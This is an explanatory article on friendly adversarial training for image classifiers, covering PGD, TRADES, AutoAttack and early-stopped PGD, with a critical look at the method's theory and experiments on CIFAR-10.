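# Friendly adversarial training: milder training attacks, robustness and clean accuracy

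## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and its cost in accuracy

Friendly adversarial training (FAT) is a way of training image classifiers so that small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture do not change its predicted label. Zhang, Xu and colleagues proposed it in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) as a milder form of adversarial training, the defence most robust classifiers use. Adversarial training works, but the resulting classifier usually makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures than the same network would after ordinary training. FAT is meant to recover some of that lost accuracy.

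An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would still see the same object. The attacker computes the alteration from the classifier itself rather than adding random noise. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until it labelled 99.2% of the test digits correctly. A simple one-step attack on the same digits reduced its accuracy to 6.4%.

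### The threat model and two kinds of accuracy

A claim of robustness means little until someone states which changes the attacker may make. That statement is the threat model. The most common one for images lets the attacker change every pixel, but none of them by more than a fixed amount ε, the perturbation radius. The permitted images then form a ball around the clean image $x$:

$$\mathcal{B}_\epsilon[x] = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

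The ℓ∞ norm $\|x' - x\|_\infty$ is the largest difference between the two images in any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers usually set ε to 8/255, so each pixel value can change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Some papers use 0.031, which is nearly the same. Researchers also normally assume that the attacker has full access to the network and its weights, which is called the white-box setting.

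The radius has to be small enough that the correct label stays the same everywhere in the ball. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of robustness necessary but not sufficient. For example, a rotated photograph usually lies far outside the ball, so the threat model doesn't cover it.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is, strictly, the share for which it labels every point in the ball around the image correctly. It can't exceed clean accuracy, because the ball includes the clean image. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size, and the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. This gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better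 attack might fool the classifier on some of those images.

### Training against the worst perturbation

Ordinary training looks for network weights that make the average loss on the training images small. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside this average. Standard adversarial training solves

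$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\tilde{x} \in \mathcal{B}_\epsilon[x_i]} \ell(f(\tilde{x}), y_i)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $\mathcal{F}$ the set of classifiers that the network can represent, $n$ the number of training images, $x_i$ the $i$-th image, $y_i$ its correct label, $\tilde{x}$ a perturbed version of the image and $\ell$ the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the point in the ball where the loss is highest. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the classifier to reduce the loss at that point.

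For a deep network the inner maximum is out of reach, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss in small steps:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\epsilon[x]}\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^{(t)}} \ell(f_\theta(x^{(t)}), y)\right)\right)$$

The starting point $x^{(0)}$ is the clean image $x$, or $x$ with a little random noise, and $x^{(t)}$ is the image after $t$ steps. The network's weights θ stay fixed during the attack, and $y$ is the correct label. The gradient ∇ gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. The sign function keeps only this direction, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly the step size α. The projection $\Pi$ then returns the result to the ball, which under the ℓ∞ norm means clipping any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε.

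On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven attack steps of size 2 and a radius of 8, measured on the 0–255 pixel scale. A pixel that starts at its clean value and moves in the same direction four times reaches the limit of 8, and the projection cancels any further movement in that direction. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack in the MNIST example, works the same way but takes a single step of length ε.

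They had reasons for wanting a strong attack. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images, the final losses were close together, which suggested that other gradient-based methods would not find much higher losses. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, implies that if the loss is smooth, the gradient at the true inner maximum gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Real networks break the theorem's assumptions, because their loss has kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the support for using it is that the worst-case loss did fall steadily in training. Training on a weaker attack could also fail completely. At large radii, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to fit those examples and showed no robustness against PGD.

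But in the same experiments, small networks trained against the strong PGD attack ended up assigning every image to one class, although ordinary training had made the same networks accurate. PGD is also slow, because each step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, still count adversarial training among the leading defences and work on reducing its computation with one-step attacks. They call this approach fast adversarial training and also abbreviate it as FAT, but it is a separate family of methods from friendly adversarial training.

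### TRADES and MART

In the standard objective the clean image enters only as the centre of the ball, and the loss applies to the perturbed image alone. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave accuracy and robustness a term each. Their method, TRADES, minimises

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\{ \ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(f(x_i)\,\|\,f(\tilde{x}_i)\right) \right\}$$

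The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If $p_c(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$ on image $x$, the divergence is

$$\sum_c p_c(x_i) \log \frac{p_c(x_i)}{p_c(\tilde{x}_i)}$$

The divergence is zero when the predictions on the clean and the perturbed image agree exactly. The perturbed image $\tilde{x}_i$ is the point in the ball where this divergence is largest, again approximated with PGD. The search has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because at the clean image the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The second term does not use the correct label, so it penalizes a change in the prediction whether or not the original prediction was right.

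The weight β, which the original paper writes as 1/λ, sets the balance between the two terms. Zhang, Xing and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, and measured robust accuracy with PGD-20 (PGD with 20 steps) at radius 0.031. Clean accuracy was 91.31% and robust accuracy 26.53% at β = 0.1, compared with 87.01% and 44.68% at β = 1, and 81.72% and 50.64% at β = 5. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 therefore added about 18 points of robust accuracy and removed about 4 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 1 to 5 added about 6 and removed about 5. On MNIST, an easier task, the same range of β lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%.

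MART (Wang et al., 2020) applies cross-entropy to the perturbed image and adds a penalty on the probability of the most likely wrong class. It also adds a KL term like that of TRADES. For each image, MART multiplies this term by one minus the probability the model assigns to the correct class on the clean image, so images the model classifies poorly get the most weight.

### Why robust accuracy depends on the attack

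A robust accuracy figure means little unless the attack is named. The best-known TRADES model has a clean accuracy of 84.92%. In their own tests at radius 0.031, Zhang, Xing and colleagues measured its robust accuracy as 81.24% under C&W, 61.38% under DeepFool and 56.61% under PGD with 20 steps. Increasing PGD to 1,000 steps lowered the figure by less than 0.2 points, to 56.43%. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested the same model with a more varied set of attacks and measured 53.08%, more than 3 points lower.

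Gradient masking can lead to far larger corrections than this one. A model that masks gradients gives an attack no useful gradient to follow, but it is not robust. PGD fails on some images that have adversarial examples within the radius, so those images look safe. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. The nine included Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which Athalye and colleagues concluded does not mask gradients.

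Masking can arise simply from the scale of a network's outputs. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class before converting these scores into probabilities. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged but drives the probability of the winning class towards 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy then shrinks towards zero, and on a computer with finite precision it becomes exactly zero. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem. PGD was ineffective against it until they divided its logits by a constant.

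Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs of gradient masking. For example, a one-step attack may beat an iterative one, or random sampling may find adversarial examples where PGD finds none. An attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed, so if a defence appears to withstand one, its evaluation is faulty. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still describes masking as one of the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later breaks, and it documents a new case in which the defence's loss surface was so jagged that plain gradient steps were unlikely to make progress.

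Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that a proper test would no longer depend on how hard the inventors of a defence tried to break it. It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, starting at 2ε and halving it when progress stalls, with cross-entropy as its loss;
- the same algorithm with a loss built from ratios of logit differences, which rescaling the logits cannot affect, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
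- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four of AutoAttack's attacks fail on it. The variety matters because different attacks fail on different models. One defence with 93.52% clean accuracy had 89.48% accuracy under the first attack and 0.00% under the second. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 published deterministic models, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test for new defences, not a conclusive one. As with any other attack, the accuracy it measures is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

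AutoAttack became the standard test largely through RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs it on submitted models at fixed radii. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues accept only models that have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. They set these rules because defences that break them often only obstruct the attack. They also invite attacks tailored to particular models, and if one reduces a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard shows the lower figure.

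### What robustness costs on CIFAR-10

The model table that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues publish with the RobustBench software shows how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. All robust accuracies in the table are for ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 8/255. Both networks below are Wide ResNets, a common family of image classifiers.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
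|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |

The ordinarily trained model misclassifies about one clean image in twenty and has no robustness to attack. TRADES classifies slightly more than half of images correctly under attack, but misclassifies about one clean image in seven. The two networks differ in depth (28 layers against 34), so the gap of almost 10 points in clean accuracy is not purely an effect of training. However, the difference in architecture does not explain the gap, because Zhang, Xing and colleagues also trained the 34-layer network in the ordinary way and reached 95.29%, which makes the gap slightly wider. Mądry and colleagues saw a similar loss on their own CIFAR-10 network, where clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3% and robust accuracy under PGD-20 reached 45.8%.

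TRADES dates from 2019, and the table now includes better results. The top entry, a much larger network from 2024, combines 93.68% clean accuracy with 73.71% robust accuracy. Researchers still dispute whether the remaining loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable, but in 2020 a researcher adopting adversarial training could expect to lose eight to ten points.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues attribute part of the drop in clean accuracy to the inner maximization. An attack succeeds as soon as the network predicts a wrong label, but PGD in standard adversarial training keeps raising the loss long after that, until its last step, and the network must then learn to classify the result correctly. Robustness is defined by the worst case, and the failure of FGSM training shows that an attack can be too weak to train on, but neither fact implies that training must use the worst attack the radius allows.

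## The friendly objective: the mildest perturbation that still fools the model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues keep the outer minimization of adversarial training, so the network still learns from one perturbed version of each training image. They change which version it learns from. Instead of the highest-loss image in the ball, they use

$$\tilde{x}_i = \underset{\tilde{x} \in \mathcal{B}_\epsilon[x_i]}{\arg\min}\ \ell(f(\tilde{x}), y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell(f(\tilde{x}), y_i) - \min_{c} \ell(f(\tilde{x}), c) \ge \rho$$

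Here $c$ runs over all the classes and ρ is a small positive number, the margin. Cross-entropy is lowest for the most probable class, so the smallest loss over all labels is the loss for the class that the network predicts. If the network predicts the correct class, the difference in the constraint is zero and the image does not qualify. The images that qualify are therefore misclassified, and their loss for the correct class is at least ρ higher than their loss for the predicted class. The friendly adversarial example is the one among these images in the ball with the lowest loss for the correct class.

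With cross-entropy, the difference in the constraint is the logarithm of the ratio of the predicted class's probability to the correct class's. A margin of 0.1 therefore requires the network to give the wrong class at least 1.11 times the probability of the correct one. Suppose a two-class network assigns "bird" probabilities of 0.70, 0.45 and 0.02 to three perturbed versions of a bird photograph. The losses are 0.36, 0.80 and 3.91. Standard adversarial training would use the last image because it has the highest loss. The friendly objective selects the middle one because it has the lower loss of the two images that the network misclassifies.

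Without the constraint, the minimization would find the image that is easiest to classify, which would not be adversarial. In their conference slides, *Friendly Adversarial Training* (2020), Zhang, Xu and colleagues call the method a "min-min formulation", which is accurate but obscures how important the constraint is. A friendly example still fools the current network, and it is mild only in its loss. The objective does not penalize the size of the perturbation, so a friendly example may lie at the edge of the ball. Attacks such as FAB, by contrast, look for the smallest change that flips the label.

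Zhang, Xu and colleagues also give a version in which ρ is a difference between two probabilities instead of two losses. The two versions usually select different images. For example, probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10 differ by as much as 0.50 and 0.40, but the first pair has a ratio of 2 and the second 1.25.

When no perturbation within the radius fools the network, the method uses the highest-loss image in the ball, as standard adversarial training does. The two methods therefore differ only on images that the current network can be made to misclassify. In practice, FAT approximates the friendly example by stopping PGD soon after the network first misclassifies the image.

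FAT discards the worst-case example on images where the methods differ. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) applies the same idea less drastically, keeping the worst-case example and replacing the clean image with a barely misclassified adversarial example.

### Why train on a mild error

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that attack and defence should have the same objective. Attackers look for a confident error, while standard adversarial training maximises the loss.

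Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the perturbed image with the highest loss may not be misclassified. Suppose that in a ten-class problem, the network gives one perturbed image a probability of 0.11 for the correct class, 0.09 for one other class and 0.10 for each of the remaining eight. It classifies this image correctly, with a cross-entropy loss of 2.21. If it gives a second perturbed image 0.49 for the correct class and 0.51 for a single wrong class, it misclassifies that image, but the loss is only 0.71. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy would therefore choose the first image over the second, even though only the second fools the network.

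Robey and colleagues therefore have the attacker maximize the logit of a wrong class minus the logit of the correct class, searching separately for each wrong class and keeping the largest difference. If the true maximum is positive, the image that attains it is an adversarial example; otherwise, the ball contains none. On a ResNet-18 trained in the standard way for CIFAR-10, their attack lowered robust accuracy at radius 8/255 to 43.64%, compared with 45.91% under 40-step PGD. This suggests that misses of this kind do occur, although some of the difference may come from the extra searches.

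But this remedy pushes the training example in the opposite direction from FAT. Both approaches make the attacker look for errors, but Robey and colleagues train on the image misclassified by the largest margin, while Zhang, Xu and colleagues train on one that barely clears the margin. With ten attack steps, the large-margin method reached 85.37% clean accuracy and 44.32% robust accuracy under AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD, against 83.71% and 44.36% for standard adversarial training. Clean accuracy therefore rose by more than 1.5 percentage points even though the method did not favor mild errors. The consistency argument is a good reason to train on errors, but it does not show how severe they should be.

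The case for mildness rests more on curriculum learning, the practice of starting a learner on easy examples and moving to harder ones. An untrained network has little chance of fitting the worst perturbations. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks on strong attacks, some ended up assigning every image to one class. Earlier methods also made the attack harder during training. Curriculum adversarial training measured difficulty by the number of PGD steps, and dynamic adversarial training measured it by how close PGD had come to a maximum. Zhang, Xu and colleagues object that somebody has to decide when to raise the difficulty. In FAT it rises without a schedule, because it takes a stronger attack to make a more robust network misclassify an example.

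This more strongly supports using mild examples at the beginning of training than at the end, when an ordinary curriculum would have reached its hardest material.

Their remaining argument concerns what they call the cross-over mixture problem, which they illustrate with a drawing of two classes of points on either side of a decision boundary. During the first few PGD steps, the perturbed points cross the boundary. By steps 6 to 10, they lie deep among the clean points of the other class. The network then has to give neighbouring points different labels, so it either learns a very contorted boundary or fails entirely. If the attack stops at the boundary, the perturbed points stay close to it and training only has to adjust the boundary locally.

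### Evidence for cross-over mixture

The drawing has two dimensions, but a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so a perturbation within a radius of 8/255 moves it only slightly towards photographs of another class. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept that mixing may not appear in the input space, so they look for it in the hidden layers, where a small change in pixels can become a large change in the network's internal representation.

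The researchers trained an eight-layer network, with six convolutional and two fully connected layers, on two CIFAR-10 classes, birds and deer. They started with clean images, then added images perturbed with a radius of 0.031 and a step size of 0.007. To see how the network represented the images, they reduced the outputs of its seventh layer to two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The clean birds and deer formed separate groups. The two classes were "significantly mixed" under PGD-20 but not under PGD-20-0, which stops perturbing an image as soon as the network misclassifies it.

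The sixth and eighth layers looked similar, and plots made with t-SNE, a non-linear method designed to keep neighbouring points together, did too. The researchers then repeated the exercise on a Wide ResNet (WRN-40-4) trained on all ten classes. They plotted three of the classes (deer, horses and trucks) at layers 38, 40 and 41, and again reported mixing under PGD-20 but little under PGD-20-0.

These plots are better evidence of separation than of mixing. PCA is a linear projection, so two groups that a line separates in the plot are also separate in the full layer. But groups that overlap in the plot's two dimensions may be far apart in a third. Zhang, Xu and colleagues judged the mixing by eye and gave no number for it.

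The comparison is also somewhat circular. The small network's last layer computes the class scores as a linear function of the seventh layer's output, so any bird that the network labels "deer", including a friendly example, must already lie on the deer side of a flat boundary in the seventh layer. PGD-20 keeps pushing examples past that boundary, while PGD-20-0 stops just beyond it, so the plots were bound to differ in roughly this way.

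Measurements by other researchers support the crossing. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports distances in the last convolutional layer of networks that classify ImageNet photographs. Many adversarial images were further from real images of their own class than is normal for that class. The great majority were much closer to the attacker's target class than the two classes are to each other on average. *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (2019) applies a nearest-neighbour classifier to each layer's output. The classifier's accuracy on adversarial images fell with depth, so the images drifted steadily away from their own class.

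It is less clear that perturbed images land on the clean images of another class, as they do in the drawing. In *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (2024), clean images clustered by class in the last layer, while perturbed images formed their own clusters, with mixed labels, that hardly overlapped the clean ones. *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs* (2021) likewise shows some perturbed aeroplanes in a region where clean images are sparse. Both papers also rely on two-dimensional maps, so they share the weakness of the original plots, but they suggest that perturbed images of different classes mix with each other more than with clean images.

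The plots of Zhang, Xu and colleagues cover particular networks under two attacks and do not connect mixing to clean accuracy. A causal claim would need a measure of mixing that predicts how much clean accuracy a network loses. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, come somewhat closer by training networks at a range of radii. As the radius grew, robust accuracy improved by less and less while clean accuracy kept falling. They attribute this partly to cross-over, since a single radius for all images pushes those near the boundary far into another class. The explanation fits the curves, but they inferred the cross-over from accuracy and did not measure it, so cross-over mixture remains a plausible hypothesis about why strong attacks hurt clean accuracy.

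### Theorem 1

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also offer a theoretical justification. It concerns the adversarial risk $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)$, the probability that the ball around a random image $X$ with correct label $Y$ contains some $X'$ that the classifier gets wrong. This is one minus robust accuracy in the strict sense. For any classifier, any data distribution and any non-negative loss that is at least 1 on every error, Theorem 1 states

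$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) \le \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(X), Y) + \mathbb{E}\,\ell^*(f(X'), Y)$$

$$\ell^* = \begin{cases} \min \ell(f(X'), Y) + \rho & \text{if } f(X') \ne Y \\ \max \ell(f(X'), Y) & \text{if } f(X') = Y \end{cases}$$

The top case applies when the ball contains an error, and the minimum is taken over all errors in the ball. Otherwise, the bottom case applies. Cross-entropy meets the condition on the loss if its logarithms have base 2, and changing the base only rescales the loss. When the model makes an error, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 1 in base 2 but can be as low as 0.69 with natural logarithms.

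The proof starts from a decomposition by Zhang, Xing and colleagues, who split the adversarial risk into two parts. The natural risk $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the probability that the classifier gets the clean image wrong. The boundary risk $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the probability that it gets the clean image right but some perturbation within the radius changes its answer. The argument then runs as follows:

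$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) &= \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f) \\
&\le \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(X), Y) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f) \\
&\le \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(X), Y) + \Pr[f(X') \ne Y] \\
&\le \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(X), Y) + \mathbb{E}\,\ell^*(f(X'), Y)
\end{aligned}$$

The second line holds because the loss is at least 1 whenever the classifier gets the clean image wrong. The third drops the requirement that the clean image be classified correctly, which can only raise the probability. The fourth replaces each error with a loss of at least 1.

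The third line gives away more than it needs to. $\Pr[f(X') \ne Y]$ is the probability that some image in the ball is an error, and that is the definition of the adversarial risk. The proof has bounded $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}$ by the clean loss plus $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}$ itself. The inequality is true, but the clean loss contributes nothing to it, and the last step alone already gives

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) \le \mathbb{E}\,\ell^*(f(X'), Y)$$

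The best-known TRADES model, with a clean accuracy of 84.92% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 53.08%, shows the size of the loss. Its natural risk is 15.08% and its boundary risk is 31.84%, which add up to an adversarial risk of 46.92%. The third line replaces the boundary risk with the adversarial risk, which raises the total to 62.00% because every misclassified clean image now counts twice.

The shorter bound suits FAT better than the published one, which includes a clean loss that Zhang, Xu and colleagues label as the term for standard test accuracy. The basic version of FAT has no such term and trains only on the perturbed images.

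They call their bound tight, and tighter than those of conventional methods such as TRADES. It is lower than the loss of standard adversarial training, because on an image that the attack can push well past the margin, the mildest error has a lower loss than the worst one. The comparison with TRADES is less apt, because the second term of TRADES ignores the correct label and bounds only the boundary risk. Theorem 1 also has no matching lower bound, whereas Zhang, Xing and colleagues proved that the TRADES bound comes arbitrarily close to equality for suitable distributions and classifiers, so no smaller bound of the same form can hold in general. In a test on the MNIST digits 1 and 3, the two sides of the TRADES bound differed by less than 0.007.

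### What the bound permits and what it does not predict

The last step of the proof relies only on the loss being at least 1 on every error and never negative. Any misclassified image in the ball therefore gives a valid bound, whether it is the mildest error, the worst or one chosen at random. When the ball contains no error, any image in it gives a valid bound, including the clean one. The image with the lowest loss would give the tightest bound in that case too. Zhang, Xu and colleagues instead use the image with the highest loss, which loosens the bound but keeps the decision boundary away from images that the network already classifies robustly. This is a sensible choice for training, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

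The theorem thus answers the possible objection that FAT's mild errors might be too weak to control the adversarial risk even in principle, but only if the search finds an error whenever one exists. If PGD returns a correctly classified image with a loss of 0.5 while an error exists elsewhere in the ball, the computed loss no longer bounds the risk for that image. Missing such errors during training can leave a network vulnerable to stronger attacks, as with the networks that learned to resist FGSM but not PGD.

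The bound also doesn't explain how training makes progress. In standard adversarial training, Danskin's theorem gives a reason to expect that a step on the highest-loss image reduces the worst-case loss. The friendly loss behaves differently. If a two-class network classifies a clean image correctly but errs by more than ρ somewhere in the ball, then it errs by exactly ρ at some other point in the ball, because its probabilities change continuously with the pixels. The loss at that point is $\log(1 + e^\rho)$ whatever the network's weights are. A training step lowers the loss on the current friendly example, but the next search returns another image with the same loss. The friendly loss for the clean image falls only once no error of margin ρ is left in the ball.

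Even minimizing the highest loss in the ball, which is an upper bound on the adversarial error, need not minimize the number of errors. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) reviews when minimizing the loss also minimizes the errors for problems with two classes. No convex loss, including two-class cross-entropy, guarantees this for every data distribution. The known counterexample is unusual because both classes are spread evenly over the same ball, so no classifier could tell them apart. For data with a smooth enough distribution, the guarantee holds exactly when the best robust classifier is unique in a suitable sense. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) gives a more negative result for restricted families of classifiers. It shows that, for convex losses maximized over the ball, the excess loss gives no useful bound on the excess adversarial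 error, under mild assumptions that most families in practical use satisfy.

Theorem 1 limits clean error only indirectly, because natural risk can't exceed adversarial risk and so any upper bound on adversarial risk also applies to natural risk. With robust accuracy near 50% on CIFAR-10, that bound would allow a classifier to misclassify half of all clean images. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a network trained on mild errors to be more accurate on clean images than one trained on the worst errors, or to be as robust.

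## Early-stopped PGD: the algorithm, its setting and its cost

Nobody can solve the friendly minimization exactly for a deep network, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues approximate it with a small change to PGD called early-stopped PGD, or PGD-K-τ. The attack increases the loss as usual but stops soon after the network misclassifies the example. K is the maximum number of steps, and τ is the number of further steps the attack takes after the misclassification.

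### The algorithm line by line

The attack starts with $\tilde{x}$ equal to the clean image $x$. While K is above zero, it repeats this round:

1. Classify $\tilde{x}$. If the label is wrong and τ is zero, stop and return $\tilde{x}$.
2. If the label is wrong and τ is above zero, lower τ by one.
3. Move each pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss, and project the result back into the ball.
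4. Lower K by one.

If the attack reaches step K, it stops and returns the current image, even if the network still classifies that image correctly. If it does, the network trains on the image with the highest loss PGD could reach, as the friendly objective requires in this case.

The check comes before the step, so if the network already misclassifies the clean image and τ is zero, the attack stops at once and training uses the image unperturbed. Standard adversarial training would push the same image further into the wrong class.

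Setting τ equal to K turns early stopping off. Because τ falls by at most one per round, it is still at least one at the check in the last round, so the attack takes all K steps, as ordinary PGD does. For an image that the network classifies correctly at the start, τ = K − 1 is enough.

### A worked example

Suppose a linear classifier with two classes gives each image a score $s$, which is positive when the predicted label is correct, and its loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-s})$. Suppose also that each step of α = 0.007 lowers the score by 0.4. A radius of 8/255 leaves room for 4.48 such steps, so the fifth step ends early at the edge of the ball and any later step changes nothing.

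An image's score starts at 1.0 and falls to 0.6, 0.2, −0.2, −0.6 and finally −0.79. The prediction becomes wrong at the third step. With τ = 0, the attack stops there, at a loss of 0.80. With τ = 1, it takes one more step and reaches a loss of 1.04, while full PGD continues to the edge and reaches 1.17. An image with a clean score of 3.0 still has a score of 1.21 at the edge, so the attack never fools the classifier and returns the same point for every τ.

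The table gives the loss of the returned image and, in brackets, the number of steps for K = 10. The last row is for an image that the classifier gets wrong before any attack.

| Clean score | τ = 0 | τ = 1 | Full PGD (τ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 (3) | 1.04 (4) | 1.17 (10) |
| 3.0 | 0.26 (10) | 0.26 (10) | 0.26 (10) |
| −0.5 | 0.97 (0) | 1.24 (1) | 2.39 (10) |

Early stopping changes the training example and saves steps only on images that the model already misclassifies or that the attack can push into the wrong class. The difference is largest for those misclassified before the attack starts.

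The algorithm also departs from the objective on that image. With a margin ρ of 0.1, the true friendly example has a score of −0.1 and a loss of 0.74. The ball around the image contains such a point, but reaching it means lowering the loss, and PGD-K-τ can only raise it. The algorithm therefore returns the clean image, which has a loss of 0.97. For the image that starts at a score of 1.0, the error is smaller (a loss of 0.80 instead of 0.74) and comes only from the size of the step that crosses the boundary.

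### How τ stands in for the margin

Zhang, Xu and colleagues describe τ × α as an approximation to ρ. Since τ × α is a change in pixel values and ρ is a difference between losses, the approximation involves an implicit conversion factor between their units.

For the linear classifier it is possible to work this factor out exactly. The loss for the correct class is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$, the loss for the wrong class is $\ln(1+e^{s})$, and the first minus the second is simply $-s$. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels with weights $w$, a step of α lowers it by $\alpha \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. As long as the image stays clear of the edge, τ extra steps therefore add

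$$\tau\,\alpha\,\|w\|_1$$

to the margin. In the example $\|w\|_1$ is 0.4/0.007, or about 57, and each extra step adds 0.4. Even τ = 0 leaves some margin, because the step that crosses the boundary lands a little beyond it (0.2 beyond it for the image that starts at 1.0).

In a deep network, the slope of the score differs between images and changes during training. A network becomes robust largely by making its scores vary less within the ball, so a given τ probably produces a smaller margin late in training than at the start. Although τ controls how far past the boundary the training examples lie, a fixed τ does not correspond to a fixed ρ.

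In an appendix, Zhang, Xu and colleagues try an alternative to early-stopped PGD that omits the projection, so the step size and number of steps, rather than a fixed radius, limit how far an image can move. They use at most ten steps, with step sizes from 0.003 to 0.015, so a pixel can change by at most 0.03 to 0.15 in total, depending on the step size. They leave better search methods and the choice of τ to further research.

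### The training loop

For each batch of images, FAT runs PGD-K-τ on every image with the network's weights fixed. It then updates the weights with one ordinary gradient descent step on the average loss over the perturbed images.

Friendly adversarial training differs from standard adversarial training only in its attack. Each image has its own counter for τ, so the images in one batch may stop after very different numbers of steps.

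The code that Zhang, Xu and colleagues published differs from the written algorithm in several details. For plain FAT, it starts the attack at a random point in the ball instead of at the clean image, and it adds a little more noise at every step. An image that the network misclassifies from the start therefore enters training with random noise on it. The random start also makes K = 10 a tight limit, because the ball is 0.062 wide and a pixel that begins at one edge needs nine steps of 0.007 to reach the other.

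The idea of stopping an attack early predates FAT. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the runner-up in the defence track of a 2018 competition on adversarial images had already used it. FAT added a simple stopping rule and an argument for it.

### The effect of τ on accuracy

To test the effect of τ, Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with every value of τ from 0 to 10. They used a ResNet-18 and the eight-layer network from their cross-over plots, which they call Small CNN. K was 10, so τ = 10 was equivalent to standard adversarial training. They trained for 80 epochs (passes through the training images) with a radius of 8/255 and a step size of 0.007. They repeated each setting five times and measured clean accuracy and robust accuracy under FGSM, PGD with 10, 20 and 100 steps, and C&W, with every attack at the training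 radius.

Clean accuracy fell steadily as τ grew. On both networks, robust accuracy rose until τ reached about 2 and then levelled off. Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that choosing τ from the range 0 to 3 is enough, but add that the useful range depends on the step size and K.

The worked example suggests why the curve for robust accuracy flattens so early. An image that takes three steps to cross the boundary reaches the edge of the ball by the fifth step, so with τ = 2 it already receives the full attack, as does any image that takes more than three. A larger τ mainly affects images that the network misclassifies from the start or after a step or two. Pushing those images deeper into the wrong class may reduce clean accuracy without adding much robustness, because the network has not yet learned to classify them. Real networks are not linear, and the experiment did not separate images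 in this way, so this explanation remains untested.

The plateau also depends on which attacks the test uses. All five follow the gradient of one of two losses, and none is AutoAttack, which was new at the time.

### Raising τ during training

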